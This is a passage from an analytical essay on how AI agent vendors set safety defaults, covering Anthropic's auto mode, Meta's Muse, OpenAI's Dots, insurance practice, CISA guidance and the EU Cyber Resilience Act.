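If it compared them with colleagues, self-selection could account for the whole difference, because auto mode was optional for these customers at the time. Suppose a company has 50 keen developers who each ship ten pull requests a month and 50 others who each ship eight. If only the keen ones turn on auto mode and the others keep the prompts, auto mode users ship 25% more even though the setting has changed nothing. Such self-selection is quite plausible, because Anthropic's own research found that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often.

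Comparing the same developers before and after they turn on auto mode would only partly help. They may turn it on just as they start a large project that suits an agent, and models were improving during the same months. The number of pull requests is also a rough measure, since one large change can contain as much work as five small ones.

Anthropic probably has the data for a better estimate. Auto mode became the default for Team customers some weeks before it did for Enterprise customers. If output among people who had never chosen a mode rose faster on the Team plan than on the Enterprise plan during those weeks, auto mode would be the most likely reason.

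The company's other headline figure, reported in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, is that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This increase comes mostly from removing the prompts. Someone who used to answer a prompt every four minutes would now answer one every 36. If the 25% figure is even roughly right, the interruptions reduced output much less than one would expect from their number, perhaps because people answered most of them in a few seconds or did other work in the meantime.

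The customer stories are more useful for understanding why companies chose auto mode. Anthropic picked the customers, so the stories probably leave out anyone who tried it and went back. But the reasons customers give fit the argument that safe defaults save work and win approval from security teams.

Before Anthropic released auto mode, a staff engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, was building his own version. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and a person reviewed the sensitive ones in Slack. Engineers hated approving commands all day, but the company had ruled out skipping the checks because it considered that too dangerous for security and legal reasons. The engineer dropped his prototype when auto mode came out, and now leaves agents running experiments overnight.

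Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager said the company used to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, and combined commands were still rejected. Because the company was already doing this configuration work, it was the kind of customer that gains most from a better default.

At Gusto, a software company for small businesses, permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypass mode. Vorwerck reports that the classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May, and takes this as evidence that it is useful without being disruptive. The figure doesn't show whether the denials were correct. At the 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks in Anthropic's March tests, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

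Some of these customers tighten the default for particular jobs. A cloud engineer at Gusto goes back to checking commands by hand when he works on live systems. The Nuro engineer checks Claude's reviews of his colleagues' code before they go out, and the manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. The Garner teams with the most valuable intellectual property had been the most sceptical, and they adjusted the classifier to suit their work. A vendor can offer both safety and flexibility if customers can easily tighten or loosen the limits.

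Anthropic clearly thinks safety helps to sell the product. Its August announcement compared auto mode with Codex's Auto-review, using attacks by an outside company, and reported that none succeeded against its current models while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's. Buyers can compare figures like these more easily than promises of safety, although it helps to know that Anthropic paid for the test. Anthropic no longer charges most customers for the classifier, so it isn't relying on them to pay extra for protection.

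### Muse and Dots

Two consumer agents launched in September 2026 with restrictive settings for their riskiest actions. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September, and OpenAI released Dots on 29 September. Both work through accounts the user connects, such as email and calendars, and can browse the web and buy things.

Meta presented safety as a reason to choose Muse. In *Introducing Muse*, the company promised protections "that no other agent provides", and Ortutay (2026) covered the launch under the headline *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's cloud. A second program, Sentinel, checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, Sentinel grants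 separate, time-limited permissions for reading and changing things, lets low-risk tasks run, and stops to ask about anything consequential.

Users choose which accounts to connect to Muse. For email, they can let it read messages but not send them. By default it asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it can use passwords and cards without seeing them. A customer therefore starts with limits similar to the shoe shop's, without having to write them.

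*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) is Meta's account of how it engineered the agent. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, which "didn't always work out as planned", and the company designed the system assuming it would make mistakes and be attacked. Meta pays up to 300,000 dollars to people who report security flaws, including up to 130,000 for planted instructions that take control of one user's agent. A large reward is more convincing than an advertisement because the company has to pay out more if its product is weak.

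OpenAI gives users a similar set of controls. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate workspace for each dot, custom rules for what the dot may do, and an independent check before it acts. Users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to the company's *Getting started with your dot*.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free, with plans at $20 and $100 a month | Included in ChatGPT plans from $20 a month |
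| Access | The user picks the accounts, and for email whether Muse may send | The user picks the accounts and what the dot may do alone |
| Purchases | Asks first and pays with a one-time card | Asks first, with a check such as Face ID, and pays with a token in place of the card |
| Check by a separate system | Yes | Yes |

The purchase controls for Dots are part of ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for American users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that both requires a security check for every purchase and hides the card details from the agent. The user sees the items, the total and the card before approving a purchase.

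Muse became popular quickly. Meta's chief executive says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent by 21 October (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them, about 2.5 million people, used it every day. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over 200 dollars. First-week sales were so high that Meta had to get its payment company, Stripe, to raise credit limits.

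These numbers are strong evidence that asking before each email and purchase doesn't prevent mass adoption, but much weaker evidence that the limits attracted anyone. Muse is free for most uses, people can message it through WhatsApp, and Meta already had an enormous audience. Nobody offered a version of Muse without the approvals, so we can't tell whether it would have done better or worse. Six weeks is too short to measure retention, and many daily users soon after a launch are just curious.

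The uptake of Dots is harder to judge. At first only subscribers paying 100 dollars a month could use them. OpenAI opened them to the 20-dollar plan on 2 December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company started small because the agents need a lot of computing power and because it wanted to learn how people used them. OpenAI says a cheaper model made the wider release possible. The lower price will therefore account for much of any jump in users this winter.

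A default will also raise the numbers in large companies. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots are on in Enterprise workspaces unless administrators opt out. A count of companies with Dots available would then include many that never made a decision about them.

OpenAI has loosened its limits in some respects. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, asked for confirmation before high-impact actions, made users watch while it sent email and refused risky actions such as bank transfers, The Decoder reported. In May 2026 ChatGPT gained read-only access to users' bank accounts, according to Quartz (2026). By November an agent could pay with the user's card after a fingerprint or face scan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that OpenAI expects people to eventually hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits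 on spending, categories or time periods. Such limits could be finer than the four broad categories in Yan's experiment, but the user would have to set them sensibly.

The way these companies earn money could affect how long the approvals last. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, so it could lose a fee whenever an approval screen gives a buyer the chance to change their mind. OpenAI wasn't taking a share of purchases when it launched Wallet. However, purchases made through Muse can qualify for free cover from Stripe's payment service, including no-fee returns and compensation for lost or damaged items. This protects users from some bad purchases and gives the company paying for the cover a reason to want fewer of them.

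Other businesses can also block an agent they don't trust. United Airlines has said it will stop agents from booking tickets, Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan block them too. An agent that can't use these companies' services can do less, however few limits its maker sets. Meta's finance chief expects more businesses to take part once agents are shown to operate safely, so a safer agent might be able to do more. But businesses may block even safe agents to keep their direct relationship with customers.

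### Surveys, purchasing rules and insurance

Security companies often publish surveys in which managers say they are worried about agents. These surveys are weak evidence about sales because the companies sell products meant to address that worry, and because a worried manager can still buy the more capable product.

Experiments in which people make real choices give better evidence. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini and colleagues ran one with smart-home devices and found that people would pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy practices. This supports Anderson's argument in one way, because the buyers had clear information that they rarely get in a shop. The result may not carry over to agents, because a restricted agent often does less, while a secure camera films as well as an insecure one.

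Purchasing rules can give buyers that information. The 2024 *Secure by Demand Guide* from CISA and the FBI suggests questions for companies to ask software suppliers, such as whether multi-factor authentication is on by default at no extra charge. Buyers of agents could similarly ask which actions the product takes without approval under its default settings. A large customer that requires safe defaults as a condition of buying can lead the vendor to change them for everyone else, including small firms that would never have asked.

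Insurers already make ordinary security measures a condition of coverage. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers found that the authentication protected only the firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. Customers who expect insurers to enforce such conditions have a reason to buy products with the required settings already on.

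Insurance for AI has so far distinguished less between safer and riskier products. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion gives the deployer a reason to limit its agent, because the deployer bears more of the loss. But it doesn't favour the safer product, as a lower premium for a sandboxed agent would, because the deployer loses the cover whichever agent it buys.

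### CISA's advice to vendors

CISA has tried to move responsibility for security from customers to vendors. In the 2023 guidance *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, CISA and other American and foreign agencies told software makers to ship products that are secure without extra configuration or charges. Many vendors publish a hardening guide explaining how to close the settings they left open. CISA recommends that products instead start closed and come with a "loosening guide" explaining which settings a customer might relax and what risk each change brings.

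OpenClaw had a no-prompt default and an optional hardened preset, which is almost exactly what CISA advises against. Under CISA's approach, new users would have started with the hardened preset, and the guide would have explained how to give the agent access to one folder, or let it run one kind of command, without lifting the other restrictions.

A guide like this could save much of the work that leads people to grant too much access. The administrators in the SECLOG experiment chose narrow fixes when they could find them quickly, so a good guide would put the narrow fix first. A poor one could do harm. When MongoDB stopped accepting remote connections by default, a user complained that the upgrade notes explained how to reopen the database without first telling people to set a password.

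The guidance also warns that every extra setting adds to the burden on users, and suggests that vendors build in the secure option and leave out the setting where they can. Snowflake is doing this by removing the option to log in with only a password. This is harder with agents, because an action that is dangerous for one customer can be the reason another buys the product.

CISA's advice is meant for makers of all software, including cloud services, so it applies to Claude Code, Codex, Muse, Dots, Copilot Studio and Now Assist. The advice is voluntary, and a vendor that expects to lose customers by shipping a closed default can ignore it, although its rivals and large buyers can then cite the guidance.

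### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force in December 2024, covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Makers must supply these products with a "secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to it, unless the product is custom-made for a business customer that has agreed to something else.

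Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required makers to report severe incidents and security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The rest of the Act, including the rule on defaults, applies from 11 December 2027. Older products are exempt from the rule unless the maker substantially modifies them after that date, and frequent updates to an agent could easily amount to such a modification. Fines for breaking the main security requirements can reach 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

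A law like this applies to competing vendors at the same time, so none of them loses sales by being the first to restrict its default settings. A vendor that did so alone could lose impatient customers to a rival that hadn't. Vendors would still compete on how easily customers can loosen the settings, and the Act doesn't stop a developer from adding a rule such as `Bash(python:*)` on the first day.

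How far the Act reaches depends on how a company delivers its agent. It includes cloud processing that the maker provides and that a product can't work without. Services that exist only in the cloud mostly fall under separate EU security rules, which apply to the provider's own operations more than to the settings its customers receive. Regulators and courts haven't settled how this applies to agents, but the likely positions are:

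| Product | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex, installed on a computer | Covered, probably along with the cloud services they depend on |
| Dots | Covered as part of the ChatGPT apps, less clearly when used only in a browser |
| Muse | Covered once Meta offers its apps in the EU |
| OpenClaw | Outside as a free, non-commercial project, with light duties for an organisation that supports it |
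| Copilot Studio and Now Assist | Mostly outside, as cloud services |

The Act therefore covers coding agents, whose makers have already worked hard on their defaults, but may not cover the company agents that employees build with their own credentials. It also mostly doesn't cover OpenClaw in its free form. A company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells in the EU would be responsible for the whole product, and would have to decide whether an agent that runs every command without asking is secure by default.

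That question isn't settled in the text, which ties the requirement to the maker's own risk assessment and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A vendor could argue that automatic review is secure enough, or that a sandbox makes prompts unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI chose different defaults for products that do nearly the same job, and both could probably defend their choice.
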